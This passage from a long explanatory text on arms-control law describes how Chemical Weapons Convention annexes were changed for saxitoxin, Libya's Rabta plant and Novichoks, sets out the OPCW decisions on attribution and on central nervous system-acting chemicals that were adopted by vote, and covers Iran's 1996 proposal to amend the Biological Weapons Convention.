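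The negotiators probably protected these provisions because they balance access against secrecy, and no government wanted a two-thirds majority to be able to change that balance. However, Article XV does not define "technical". The Council first decides whether a proposal qualifies, and the Conference makes the final decision if a party objects.

### Shellfish tests, 1999

The first change concerned saxitoxin, a poison that marine algae produce. It builds up in shellfish and can kill people who eat them. Saxitoxin is on Schedule 1, the list of chemicals with little or no peaceful use, and the Verification Annex required states to give 30 days' notice before sending any amount abroad.

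Food-safety laboratories needed tiny quantities of pure saxitoxin to calibrate the test they used on shellfish. More than 30 countries had monitoring programmes, and only one test was internationally accepted for certifying shellfish as safe to eat. The OPCW's *Technical Seminar on Saxitoxin* (1998) reported that deliveries could now take six or eight weeks instead of days. One supplier shipped saxitoxin in units of 360 micrograms, far less than a lethal dose. Supplies of a radioactive form used in research had stopped, except in countries that could purify saxitoxin themselves, and some work on antidotes had also stopped.

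Thirteen scientists at the seminar signed a statement that the 30-day wait put lives at risk. They suggested that transfers of less than five milligrams could meet urgent needs. The parties adopted a similar change, and a state may now send up to five milligrams for medical or diagnostic purposes if it gives notice by the time of the transfer.

The change took effect on 31 October 1999, about 13 months after the seminar. Governments still had to bring their own laws into line, but the treaty change did not have to wait for them. According to the OPCW's *Amendments to National Implementing Legislation* (2000), several were still doing so in January 2000. Finland was the first to report that it had finished, and had timed its new law to start on the same day as the treaty change.

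### Libya's factory, 2005

The second change was harder to describe as technical. Libya gave up its chemical weapons programme in late 2003, and the CWC came into force for it on 5 February 2004. Libya wanted to convert a former weapons factory at Rabta into a plant making cheap vaccines and medicines for Africa. The treaty allows such conversions in exceptional cases, but the Verification Annex required states to complete them by 29 April 2003, which was before Libya joined.

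The United States, Britain and Italy worked with Libya on a change to the annex. An American diplomatic cable from June 2004, published in Scoop's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)*, gives one side's account of the negotiations. Germany privately argued that the quick procedure could not be used to change the deadline, which was a matter of substance. It also said it would have to put a technical change through its national parliament and its 16 state parliaments, as with saxitoxin. It would have preferred a Council decision or agreed wording in a report.

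Germany feared that Russia would use the technical change as a precedent for extending its own deadlines for destroying chemical weapons. The Americans replied that Germany's alternative would make this easier, because it would treat the extension as trivial. Germany's fear was reasonable, because the treaty's outer limit for destroying stockpiles, 15 years after its entry into force, is also in the Verification Annex.

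France accepted the procedure but not the text, which let the Council and the Conference set deadlines case by case. It wanted a single deadline for all latecomers of April 2009, 12 years after the treaty came into force. The American delegation objected that this would give Libya more time than it needed and a state that joined in 2008 only a year. The final text kept the case-by-case approach but added a limit of six years after the treaty enters into force for the state concerned. The Americans had suggested offering France a limit of this kind.

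India and Pakistan had doubts about the format and scope of the proposal, and Russia was the last to agree. According to another American cable, Scoop's *Cablegate*, the proposal crowded out progress on everything else at the Council's October session, including the 2005 budget. On 14 October the Council recommended the change. The OPCW (2004) noted that the recommendation did not alter the treaty's articles.

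No party objected. The change took effect on 31 January 2005, 90 days after the parties received the recommendation, according to a draft of the OPCW's annual report (OPCW, 2005). The usual 180-day wait did not apply, presumably because the Council had recommended a shorter one. In its public announcement, the OPCW (2005) said the change also approved the conversion of Rabta. Inspectors would visit the plant during the work and for ten years afterwards. The organisation hoped the new option would encourage the 27 states still outside the treaty to join.

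Most people would barely call a rule technical if it decides whether a country may keep a former weapons factory. This one passed as a technical change because no party was willing to object. If Germany had objected, the Conference would have had to decide the question, and a two-thirds vote could have overruled Germany.

### Two proposals after Salisbury

The schedules themselves stayed the same for more than twenty years. On 4 March 2018, a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer living in Britain, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. At the end of June, two residents of nearby Amesbury came into contact with the same type of nerve agent in a discarded perfume bottle. One of them, Dawn Sturgess, died. Britain accused Russia of the Salisbury attack and, together with its allies, expelled more than 100 Russian diplomats. Russia denied the accusation.

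The agent was a Novichok, one of a group that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. OPCW experts confirmed its identity, but it was not on any schedule. According to Costanzi and Koblentz, Western governments knew about the Novichoks by the 1990s but chose not to raise them when they negotiated the treaty, because they did not want to expose their intelligence sources or draw other countries' attention to a new type of weapon. Secrecy became less useful after Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist from the Soviet programme, published the agents' structures in a book.

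The general-purpose criterion already made it illegal to use a Novichok as a weapon. Adding the agents to Schedule 1 would also require states to declare facilities that worked with them and open those facilities to inspection. After the attack, the Director-General asked the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board to collect published information on new nerve agents. The board reportedly found no peaceful use for Novichoks.

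On 16 October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks. Russia submitted its own proposal on 29 November. It had five parts:

1. a few members of one of the two families in the joint proposal
2. a single member of the other family
3. a single Novichok from outside both families
4. two families of carbamates, which attack the same enzyme in the body as Novichoks but have a different chemical structure
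5. another group of phosphorus compounds, which some sources had described as Novichoks

The United States had studied the carbamates in the fourth part as possible weapons during the Cold War but never made weapons from them. Russia's proposal would therefore put products of American research on the same list as products of Soviet research.

The joint proposal was also much broader than Russia's. It defined each family by a general formula in which several carbon chains could have up to ten atoms. For the family that includes the agent reportedly used in Salisbury, this formula covers more than 6,000 compounds, even without counting branched or ring-shaped chains. Russia's text for the same family covered only the two shortest chains, methyl and ethyl, in three positions, which gives six compounds.

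### Objection and bargaining

The joint proposal took nearly all the time the rules allowed. The Director-General sent out his evaluation on 14 December 2018, the 59th day, and the Council recommended adoption by consensus on 14 January 2019, the 90th. In April, Russia used its right to object. The Conference's decision, the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), mentions the objection without naming the state, but Costanzi and Koblentz identify it as Russia.

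The Council considered Russia's five-part proposal on 25 February and did not recommend it. Members disagreed only about the fifth part, but this held up the other four as well. Some did not think that the fifth part's chemicals met the treaty's guidelines for Schedule 1, and OPCW staff had reached the same conclusion.

According to the OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), a party also objected to the outcome of the February meeting. The objector was presumably Russia again, since a rejection becomes final if nobody objects. The two objections sent both proposals to the Conference that November.

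On 30 April, Russia suggested talks with the three Western sponsors to merge the proposals into a compromise. The sponsors refused to merge them and insisted that the Conference take two separate decisions, so Russia could not make its support for the joint proposal conditional on acceptance of its own fifth part. The four governments still consulted each other, with OPCW staff taking part, and on 24 September Russia submitted a new version of its proposal without the fifth part.

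According to Costanzi and Koblentz, Russia made this concession because it recognized that it could not win support for those chemicals. The voting rule probably mattered too. Russia could delay the joint proposal by objecting, but it would have needed more than a third of the votes to defeat the proposal at the Conference, where it had lost contested votes the year before. By dropping the fifth part, Russia got the other four onto the schedule and avoided another likely defeat.

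The Conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019. Richard Guthrie, who covered the session for a coalition of non-governmental organisations, reported in CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019) that no delegation asked to speak and that the chair adopted both texts with one fall of the gavel, to applause. The delegates then turned to the budget, where Russia and China objected so strongly that the United States called for a roll-call vote.

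The Director-General notified the parties on 10 December, and both changes took effect on 7 June 2020, 600 days after the joint proposal. If Russia had not objected, the joint proposal could have taken effect in about October 2019, roughly eight months earlier.

Although Canada was one of the sponsors, its government's *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021) gives a later date, 5 February 2021, for when the changes came into force for Canada. Article XV sets a single date for all parties, so the difference probably reflects Canadian domestic procedure.

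### What the parties added and left out

China Daily's *Chemical Weapons Convention Annex to be amended for 1st time* (2019) reported that the OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, called the decisions the first update to the treaty's Annex on Chemicals. The OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) lists the new entries as numbers 13 to 16.

The Novichoks in the table differ in two ways. They can be phosphonates, in which a carbon atom is attached directly to the central phosphorus atom, or phosphates, in which an oxygen atom links the two. Their nitrogen-containing side branch can be an amidine or a guanidine.

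| Chemicals | Joint proposal | Russia's first proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phosphonates with an amidine branch | Whole family | One compound | Whole family (entry 13) |
| Phosphates with an amidine branch | Whole family | Six compounds | Whole family (entry 14) |
| Phosphonates with a guanidine branch | None | One compound | One compound (entry 15) |
| Phosphates with a guanidine branch | None | None | Not listed |
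| Carbamates | None | Two families | Two families (entry 16) |
| Russia's fifth group | None | Included | Not listed |

Where the proposals overlapped, the broader Western version took effect. Russia's compounds from those two families appear in the consolidated text only as examples.

A state that makes the newly listed chemicals at a small production facility must describe the facility to the OPCW. It must also report other sites that work with them for research, medical or protective purposes, and declare each year what it plans to do there. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes are exempt from these duties. The OPCW (2020) issued guidance for the period starting 7 June.

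Costanzi and Koblentz note that the new entries did not require a state to declare a site it had already dismantled. In April 2018, Russia announced that it would demolish the institute at Shikhany where, according to former Soviet scientists, the Novichok work began. If it finished before June 2020, it did not have to declare the institute under the new entries.

Costanzi and Koblentz argued that the parties should go further and schedule the whole family to which entry 15 belongs, because anyone trying to avoid the rules could otherwise make a close relative of the one listed compound. They also wanted to add the phosphates with a guanidine branch, which Mirzayanov had described, and more carbamates, some reportedly as potent as the nerve agent VX.

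The parties also added no precursors, the chemicals used to make the final agent, to Schedule 1. Koblentz co-wrote an article on this problem after a Novichok poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in August 2020. A summary by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes international coverage of Novichoks and their precursors as uneven. The general-purpose criterion still bans all of these chemicals as weapons, but the Schedule 1 declaration and inspection rules do not apply to unlisted ones.

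### Why these changes succeeded

The Salisbury attack prompted the 2019 decisions. Western governments had known about the Novichoks for decades but proposed listing them only after someone had used one in Britain. The attack also made agreement harder, because Russia was accused of it and, as a party to the convention, could object. Under the rules for a full amendment, a negative vote from Russia alone would have defeated the joint proposal.

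Russia's own proposal made it easier for Russia to accept the result. Russia has always denied developing Novichoks, so a list containing only those agents would have looked like a judgement against it. Adding the carbamates meant that the list also covered chemicals from American research. The sponsors gave up little, since the four parts of its proposal that Russia kept did not narrow the sponsors' text.

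Most governments also had little at stake, because the chemicals had no known commercial importance and few countries had facilities to declare. In August 2019, the US Department of Commerce asked companies whether the new entries would affect them. The more contentious budget debate on the same day suggests that the parties had not become more cooperative in general.

The earlier changes help separate these explanations. Neither the saxitoxin change nor the Libyan one followed an attack. France drafted a rival text for the Libyan change, but the parties adopted two competing proposals together only in 2019. All three changes were narrow, and none required ratification. Those two features therefore look more important than the special circumstances of 2019. However, three cases are few, and proposals that governments quietly dropped would be easy to miss.

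The lack of a ratification requirement probably mattered most in 2019. Because the Conference acted by consensus, making the same change by amendment could have required ratification by well over a hundred states, any of which could have delayed it indefinitely. Instead, the new entries applied to every party just over six months after the decision, including parties whose parliaments had never discussed them.

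## New OPCW powers and readings adopted by vote

The annex procedure cannot change the CWC's articles, and no state has yet succeeded in passing an amendment. States that wanted the OPCW to do something new have instead put decisions to a vote in the Conference of the States Parties. In 2018 the Conference directed the organisation's staff to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. In 2021 it adopted a reading of the treaty under which police may not spray anaesthetics and similar chemicals at people. Russia argues that both decisions were in effect amendments, so its vote against them should have been enough to block them.

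### How the Conference votes

Each party has one vote in the Conference. Under Article VIII of the CWC, the parties should decide matters of substance by consensus if possible. If they cannot agree, the chair postpones the vote for 24 hours and tries to broker consensus. If that fails, the decision requires a two-thirds majority of members present and voting, unless the Convention sets a different rule, as Article XV does for amendments. Abstentions do not count as votes. A quorum is 97 of the 193 parties, so if exactly 97 attended and all voted, 65 votes would carry a decision.

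FDD's *OPCW Member States Must Counter Russian Obstruction* (2021), a memo urging governments to outvote Russia, says this rule lets the OPCW act in cases where a single member could block many other international bodies.

Some decisions of this kind cause no dispute. In November 2017 the Conference revised the OPCW's confidentiality policy, a detailed rulebook that ranks below the treaty's Confidentiality Annex. The Director-General or any party may propose a change, which goes through the Executive Council to the Conference for approval. The published decision, OPCW (2017), contains no record of a vote, and no parliament had to ratify the revision. Much of it was minor updating, such as replacing references to diskettes and undeveloped film. But it also gave the rights of inspected states to states involved in fact-finding missions and other operations that do not count as inspections.

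### The 2018 decision on identifying attackers

From 2015 a joint team of UN and OPCW investigators, working under a Security Council mandate, identified the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. It blamed Syrian government forces for three attacks in 2014 and 2015 and for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and Islamic State for two others. The mandate ran out in November 2017 after Russia vetoed its renewal. The OPCW's own Fact-Finding Mission kept working in Syria, but its job was to establish whether chemical weapons had been used, not who had used them.

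Eleven states asked for a special session of the Conference, which met on 26 and 27 June 2018, less than four months after the Salisbury attack. Britain proposed a decision with the support of 30 other countries. Opponents moved five amendments to the British text, none of which won more than 23 votes. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018), the Conference then adopted the text by 82 votes to 24, above the 71 needed for a two-thirds majority. *Chemical weapons*, Caitríona McLeish's chapter for the Swedish peace institute SIPRI, records 26 abstentions. Russia, Iran, Syria, China, India, South Africa and the Philippines were among the 24 states that voted against the decision.

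The OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) instructs the secretariat to identify the perpetrators of a chemical attack in Syria whenever the Fact-Finding Mission finds that one took place or probably did, unless the earlier joint team already reported on the case. It also allows any party investigating a possible attack on its own territory to ask the Director-General for experts to help identify those responsible.

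The secretariat set up an Investigation and Identification Team to do the work in Syria. By January 2026 the team had issued five reports covering seven attacks, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. It attributed three attacks at Ltamenah and one each at Saraqib, Douma and Kafr Zeita to Syrian forces, and one at Marea to Islamic State. The team concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder at Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people whom the team could name, according to The Brussels Times' *OPCW implicates Syrian air force as EU condemns chemical weapon attacks*. The team's standard of proof is "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than that for a criminal conviction.

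The team cannot punish anyone, but other OPCW bodies have acted on its findings. After the team's first report, on Ltamenah, the Executive Council voted to condemn Syria's use of chemical weapons, according to HSToday. In April 2021 the Conference voted 87 to 15 to suspend some of Syria's rights as a party, including its right to vote. Article XII of the CWC expressly allows such suspensions, so the Conference needed no new power. The CSTO (2021), a military alliance led by Russia, opposed the suspension because it relied on the conclusions of an "illegitimate body".

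### Whether identifying attackers required an amendment

Russia says that only the UN Security Council may assign blame to states. Georgy Kalamanov, who led its delegation in June 2018, called attribution one of the most important parts of the Council's power to coerce states. This argument is weak because the UN Charter gives the Council primary, not sole, responsibility for peace and security, and UN human rights investigators had already blamed Syrian forces for chemical attacks without the Council's authorisation. Naming an attacker in a report also doesn't coerce anyone. Article XII of the CWC requires the Conference to bring especially grave cases to both the UN General Assembly and the Security Council, which would be difficult if the Conference could not form a view on who was responsible.

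The argument from Article XV deserves more weight. *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A. V. Shulgin* (Shulgin, 2019), delivered to the Conference by Russia's ambassador to the OPCW, argues that changes affecting the essence of the Convention require consensus. At the 2023 Review Conference, the Russian Federation (2023) said that fundamental amendments needed the support of all parties "without exception". Article XV is slightly less strict, because parties may abstain or stay away, but an amendment still needs 97 votes in favour and none against. The 2018 decision had 82 votes in favour and 24 against, so it would have failed as an amendment on both counts.

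The Convention describes in detail how inspectors should investigate an alleged attack, but it never tells them to name the attacker. Iran raised this point after the vote. It has some support from 2015, when governments that wanted to identify attackers in Syria sought a mandate from the Security Council instead of the Conference. But they may have done so simply because they wanted the Security Council's authority over Syria, not because they thought the OPCW lacked the power.

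Supporters reply that attribution was always within the Convention's scope. They rely mainly on Article VIII, which requires the Conference to review compliance and promote the Convention's object and purpose, and lets it decide any matter within the scope of the Convention. Using a chemical weapon breaches Article I, so the Conference can hardly review compliance after an attack without asking who carried it out.

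The Verification Annex also helps them, because it requires inspectors to report any information that might serve to identify the origin of the weapons used. The 2018 decision closely follows this wording, directing the secretariat to identify perpetrators by reporting information "potentially relevant to the origin" of the weapons.

International courts accept that an organisation can have powers its founding treaty does not mention. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that the UN had such powers where it needed them to carry out its duties. But in 1996 the court refused to answer a question from the World Health Organization (WHO) about the legality of using nuclear weapons, because the question fell outside the WHO's field. The 1949 case is the closer comparison, because ensuring compliance with the ban on chemical weapons is the OPCW's central task.

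The supporters' argument has a weakness, because the Conference judges the scope of its own powers by the same two-thirds majority. If that majority could adopt any new power by calling it implementation, the veto in Article XV would protect no state. Under Article XIV, the Conference or the Executive Council may, with the General Assembly's authorisation, ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, which would be a neutral way to settle such a question. Neither appears to have asked for one about attribution.

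On balance, the supporters have the better case for this decision, mainly because it directed the OPCW's staff and gave states no new duty to declare, destroy or open anything. Their reasoning would not justify a decision that imposed such a duty.

The decision cost its opponents money, because every party contributes to the OPCW's budget. In October 2018 a budget that included funds for attribution failed by one vote in the Executive Council, with 27 in favour, five against and eight abstaining. The Council needs two-thirds of all its 41 members, or 28, to decide a matter of substance. The following month the Conference passed the budget by 99 votes to 27. Russia has also objected to voluntary funding, which Shulgin said would amount to sponsors hiring investigators to produce the conclusions they wanted.

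### The 2021 decision on central nervous system chemicals

In October 2002, Russian forces ended a hostage siege in a Moscow theatre by filling the building with an aerosol of anaesthetic chemicals. The siege left 129 hostages dead, according to an American government statement that Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents* reported. (The headline is misleading, because anaesthetics are not nerve agents in the usual sense.)

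The CWC permits toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". Tear gas qualifies as a riot control agent because its irritating effects soon wear off. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board concluded that anaesthetics and sedatives, which act on the central nervous system and can stop a person breathing, are not riot control agents. It also warned that they can have a very low safety margin as aerosols, because the aerosol spreads unevenly, people react differently to the same dose, and the user needs the chemical to work fast.

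The treaty did not settle whether police could use these chemicals. It permits "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes", and the word "including" suggests that law enforcement covers more than riot control, so a government could argue that other chemicals were allowed. The opposing argument relies on the general-purpose criterion, which allows toxic chemicals only in types and quantities consistent with a permitted purpose. An aerosol that may kill the people the police are trying to rescue is hardly of a type consistent with law enforcement.

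Australia, Switzerland and the United States led the effort to rule this use out. In a joint statement published by the OPCW (2021), the sponsors said that action was due after more than a decade of advocacy. They had put a draft to the Executive Council in October 2019. According to slides by Malcolm Dando (2020), a British specialist on chemical and biological weapons, Russia instead proposed an extensive study that would have had to define terms such as "central nervous system-acting chemicals". The Executive Council recommended the draft in March 2021. Switzerland (2022) explained that it asked for a roll-call vote in the Conference because consensus seemed impossible. The Conference adopted the decision on 1 December 2021 by 85 votes to ten.

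Before the vote, Russia's deputy industry minister, Oleg Ryazantsev (2021), in *Statement by Mr O. N. Ryazantsev*, accused the sponsors of "complete and total disregard" for the procedures for changing the Convention. TASS reported that Russia's ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Antonov, told the media afterwards that OPCW bodies could take decisions only by consensus and that this decision would have no "legal or practical meaning". Some governments were uneasy about the method but did not oppose the aim. The State of Palestine (2021) abstained, citing the Convention's "procedural and substantive integrity", but said it did not object to efforts to prohibit the practice.

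Antonov was wrong about consensus, since Article VIII allows a vote. He was on firmer ground in questioning the decision's legal effect.

### What the two decisions bind states to do

| | 2018 decision | 2021 decision |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for and against | 82 to 24 | 85 to 10 |
| Votes needed under Article VIII | 71 | 64 |
| Votes needed for an amendment | 97, with none against | 97, with none against |
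| Main effect | Gives the secretariat a new task | Records a reading of the treaty |
| New reporting or inspection duties for states | None | None |

Under the OPCW's decision *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), the aerosolised use of these chemicals "is understood to be inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". The decision covers aerosols but not injections, and it does not affect other permitted purposes, such as medicine. It names no chemicals and does not require states to declare their stocks, destroy them or show them to inspectors. The understanding depends on the current state of science, which the Scientific Advisory Board must keep under review.

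Supporters described the decision in two ways. Dando quoted a statement in its favour saying that it would impose no new obligations and require no changes to the Convention. But the Swiss government's *Understanding regarding the aerosolized use of central nervous system-acting chemicals* (2021), a press release from the day of the vote, said the parties had decided that the practice "be forbidden". These descriptions are compatible only if the treaty already prohibited the practice, in which case all 193 parties were bound before the vote. Otherwise, 85 votes could not create the prohibition, especially for the ten states that voted no.

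The states that supported the decision would now find it hard to claim that the law enforcement exemption covers such aerosols. *Treating People Like Roaches*, a post on the legal blog Law in Action, points out that the ten opponents may not feel constrained. As in the whaling case, a reading adopted over their objections is not an agreement between the parties. A court could treat the decision as the view of a large majority, but it would have to interpret the treaty for itself.

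Opponents can also refuse to recognise a decision about the organisation's work, but they are less able to obstruct it. In July 2018 Shulgin said that Russia would not abide by the attribution decision "under any circumstances", according to TASS. The team began work anyway, because it needed staff, money and evidence more than Russia's approval. However, a vote in The Hague cannot get investigators into a country whose government will not admit them.

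Deciding by vote also does political damage. According to McLeish, the argument over attribution dominated the November 2018 Review Conference, which ended without an agreed report. France then issued a declaration on behalf of 57 states, and Russia issued one on behalf of 26. Even so, the parties adopted the Novichok changes by consensus a year later.

### Disputes in 2025 and 2026

Russia has not softened its position. In October 2025 its representative, Vladimir Tarabrin, told the Executive Council that the OPCW had no right to identify users of chemical weapons and that the 2018 decision concerned only Syria (TASS, *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons*, 2025). He was partly right about the decision's scope, since the secretariat's standing mandate is limited to Syria, but any party may ask for expert help in identifying an attacker on its own territory. He also objected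 to the creation of a new OPCW body for such investigations (TASS, *OPCW's new 'blame office' undermines organization's credibility*).

Syria itself has stopped resisting. The government that replaced Bashar al-Assad's in December 2024 helped the team with the Kafr Zeita report, and on 9 July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's rights. *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (Eyon, 2026), an article for Syria's state news agency, reports that the Council decided by consensus. Russia had no seat on the Council at the time, so the consensus did not require its agreement.

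The dispute has since moved to Ukraine. In November 2026 the Ukrainian government published a 79-page report that blamed Russian troops for a tear-gas attack in 2024. The CWC allows police to use tear gas but bans it as a method of warfare. Thirty-five countries and the EU welcomed the report, while Russia's envoy claimed that it relied on a fabricated social media post (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). OPCW staff confirmed that Ukraine's handling of evidence met their standards, but they did not name the attacker themselves.

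Britain wants the OPCW to take that further step. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* calls for "independent OPCW identification of those responsible". Ukraine could already ask for experts under the 2018 decision. A standing team with the same mandate as the one for Syria would probably need a new decision, and therefore another two-thirds vote.

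At the same session, Russia failed for the fourth year running to win a seat on the Executive Council. TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote* reports that it received 46 votes, down from 65 in 2023. Tarabrin complained that allied countries now held more than a third of the seats and that their bloc could change the Convention's provisions "as it wishes", according to TASS's *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc*. A bloc with a third of the seats can block a Council decision but cannot pass one.

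The 46 states that voted for Russia in the election could still affect a Conference vote on a new attribution mandate for Ukraine. They might not all oppose it, but if all 46 did, the mandate's supporters would need 92 votes, more than either the 2018 or the 2021 decision received.

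## Iran's 1996 proposal to amend the Biological Weapons Convention

In 1996, Iran proposed amending the BWC to add "use" to the acts it bans. Instead of amending the convention, the parties declared that it already banned use. No other state seems to have formally proposed an amendment to the BWC, and the parties have never adopted one. The parties adopt their interpretations of the BWC by consensus, which avoids a problem with the OPCW's 2021 interpretation of the CWC. Ten states voted against that interpretation, so its legal effect on them is doubtful.

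### The missing word

Neither the BWC's title nor Article I mentions use, although the title of the CWC, which states negotiated some twenty years later, does.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use in war of poison gas and, at Poland's suggestion, of "bacteriological methods of warfare". It did not stop states from making or storing such weapons, and the BWC filled that gap for biological weapons. CBW Events (2024) notes that the BWC's negotiators disagreed about how it should treat use.

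In January 2021, Tuzmukhamedov counted 38 BWC parties that had not joined the Protocol. Other states joined with reservations, which are statements limiting what a state accepts. Some of these states kept a right to use the banned weapons against countries outside the Protocol, or in retaliation against a party that broke it.

Article VIII of the BWC leaves states' obligations under the 1925 Geneva Protocol unchanged. Goldblat (1997) concluded in *The Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview for the Red Cross's journal, that states' reservations to the Protocol therefore survived too. A state could thus promise never to possess biological weapons "in any circumstances" while still claiming a right to retaliate with them. When China joined the BWC in 1984, it called the lack of an explicit ban on use a defect that the parties should correct "at an appropriate time".

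The case for an implied ban is nevertheless strong. A state cannot normally use a weapon that it may not make, acquire or keep. Tuzmukhamedov adds that "never in any circumstances" leaves no exception for retaliation. Article I also bans equipment designed to deliver biological agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". That wording covers more than war between states, so the implied ban is in this respect broader than the Protocol's explicit one.

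The Convention may have a narrow gap, because a state that bombed a foreign laboratory to spread the pathogens stored there would arguably be using them as a weapon without ever having possessed them. But Iran's argument in 1996 was mainly about retaliation and rival interpretations.

### Iran's case and the objections

The Fourth Review Conference opened in Geneva on 25 November 1996. Iran proposed its amendment on the first day, according to *The Fourth BWC Review Conference* (Pearson, *Arms Control Today*, 1997). Its delegation called the omission of the word "use" "a major oversight". Iran wanted a ban that did not depend on interpretation, and it argued that the Geneva Protocol reservations could allow states to take a different view of whether use was banned.

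Iran had reason to distrust unwritten limits. Iraq belonged to the Geneva Protocol but had attacked Iranian troops with chemical weapons in the 1980s. By October 1995, UN inspectors had also established that Iraq had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents before the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had authorised their launch in advance as retaliation if it came under nuclear, rather than biological, attack.

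The conference sent Iran's working paper to its Committee of the Whole, which any delegation could attend. According to the Fourth BWC Review Conference's *Report of the Committee of the Whole* (1996), the committee met six times between 27 and 29 November. In those three days it also had to review all fifteen articles and discuss the continuing talks on verification.

The chairman's summary from the Fourth BWC Review Conference gives both sides' arguments but rarely names the states that made them. All delegations condemned the use of biological weapons. Many said that Article I already banned their use by implication, citing the preamble, earlier final declarations and a 1988 Security Council resolution on investigating alleged attacks. They argued that the drafters meant the BWC to complement the Geneva Protocol, so it did not need to repeat the Protocol's ban.

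One delegation disagreed and quoted the negotiating record. It suggested that the drafters might have left use out of Article I because some states wanted to keep their right to retaliate. If so, the omission was evidence against an implied ban on use. This was the best argument for an amendment because it challenged the assumption that everyone had always read Article I the same way.

Opponents of an amendment had three main worries:

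- Changing one article might encourage states to reopen others and weaken the convention.
- States that did not accept the new text might appear to condone the use of biological weapons.
- Governments would have to ratify the change and might need new national laws.

The first worry was political. A negotiation over Article I could attract proposals much less welcome than Iran's, since Article XI lets any party propose any amendment at any time, whether or not Iran's succeeded. Supporters pointed out that the drafters had included Article XI because they expected the convention to need changes, but this did not remove the risk.

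The second, more serious worry was that the amendment would bind only the states that accepted it, so a state bound only by the old text could argue that it could still lawfully use biological weapons. Even proposing the amendment carried a similar risk. If the parties rejected it without explanation, a state could later cite the rejection as evidence that Article I did not cover use.

Supporters reasonably answered the third worry by saying that governments should not find it very hard to ratify an amendment that only spelled out an existing ban. However, the IAEA's one-word budget amendment shows that governments can neglect even a simple and uncontroversial text for decades.

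### A procedure with no forum

The committee also had to decide how to handle the proposal, because Article XI sets out no procedure. Many delegations turned to the default rule in Article 40 of the Vienna Convention, and the three depositaries reported that they were circulating Iran's text to all parties.

Delegations suggested that the depositaries could call a special conference after governments had time to study the text, or that the special conference already expected on verification could consider the amendment. One delegation wanted the parties to adopt the amendment only by consensus, which would have given every state a veto that is not in Article XI.

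On 2 December, the UN's Office of the Legal Counsel in New York sent the conference's Secretary-General a one-page message about Iran's proposal. The conference issued it as a document the next day. The UN's catalogue entry, *Facsimile dated 96/12/02 to the Secretary-General of the Biological Weapons Convention Review* (1996), gives the message's subject but not its advice. The message probably dealt with procedure, which delegates had been debating the week before.

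The Fourth BWC Review Conference noted Iran's proposal in its *Final Declaration* (1996) and encouraged all parties to tell the depositaries whether the convention needed amending. It also asked the depositaries to take whatever steps a majority of parties requested, which could include calling a conference to decide on the proposal.

This condition was hard to meet. The BWC had about 140 parties, so 71 would have had to request a conference, nearly as many as the 77 that had attended the Review Conference in Geneva. Most of the delegations there had just heard that the amendment was unnecessary.

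The conference also repeated a 1991 statement that parties should, in principle, apply Article XI in a way that does not affect the convention's universality. The statement does not change the legal threshold, but opponents of any amendment can cite it to argue for waiting until everyone agrees.

The depositaries do not seem to have published a count of the replies. They never convened a conference on the proposal, presumably because a majority never asked for one. In June 1997, Goldblat reported that many states opposed the proposal. At the Fifth Review Conference in 2001, delegates agreed on a draft paragraph about Article XI that kept the sentence about universality but no longer mentioned Iran.

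Governments never voted the amendment down. The conference had made further action depend on a majority taking the initiative, so governments could stop the proposal by doing nothing.

### The declaration that replaced the amendment

As an alternative, South Africa had proposed that the final declaration state the parties' shared view of Article I, and many delegations supported this approach. The conference declared that a party's use of biological agents or toxins "in any way and under any circumstances" for anything other than protective or peaceful purposes is "effectively a violation of Article I". This wording leaves no exception for retaliation.

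The conference also declared that Geneva Protocol reservations keeping a right to retaliate with biological weapons were "totally incompatible" with the BWC's ban, and it called on states to withdraw them. This answered most of Iran's argument without changing the treaty.

BWC parties call a shared reading of this kind an "additional understanding". A Review Conference adopts it by consensus, and states do not have to ratify it. The conference records it in its final declaration under the relevant article.

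Parties had already used final declarations to keep Article I up to date with science. *The Fifth BTWC Review Conference*, a paper Pearson wrote for delegates to the 2001 meeting, traces how the declarations' wording on Article I expanded. The table adds the later conferences.

| Review Conference | Main understandings on Article I |
|---|---|
| First, 1980 | The article is broad enough to cover recent scientific developments |
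| Second, 1986 | It covers genetic engineering and synthetic versions of natural toxins |
| Third, 1991 | It covers agents and toxins that people have altered as well as created |
| Fourth, 1996 | It covers the components of agents and toxins, and work based on genome studies; use is a violation |
| Fifth, 2001–2002 | No final declaration |
| Sixth, 2006 | Use is a violation |
| Seventh, 2011 | The article covers all relevant fields of science; use is a violation |
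| Eighth, 2016 | Use is a violation |
| Ninth, 2022 | No final declaration |

Without the word "components", a laboratory might work with part of a virus or toxin and claim that the convention covered only the complete agent. Pearson's 1997 article called the addition a significant extension of the BWC's scope because it removed this ambiguity. In 2011 the Seventh BWC Review Conference adopted the still broader wording about fields of science outside biology.

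### How far an understanding can replace an amendment

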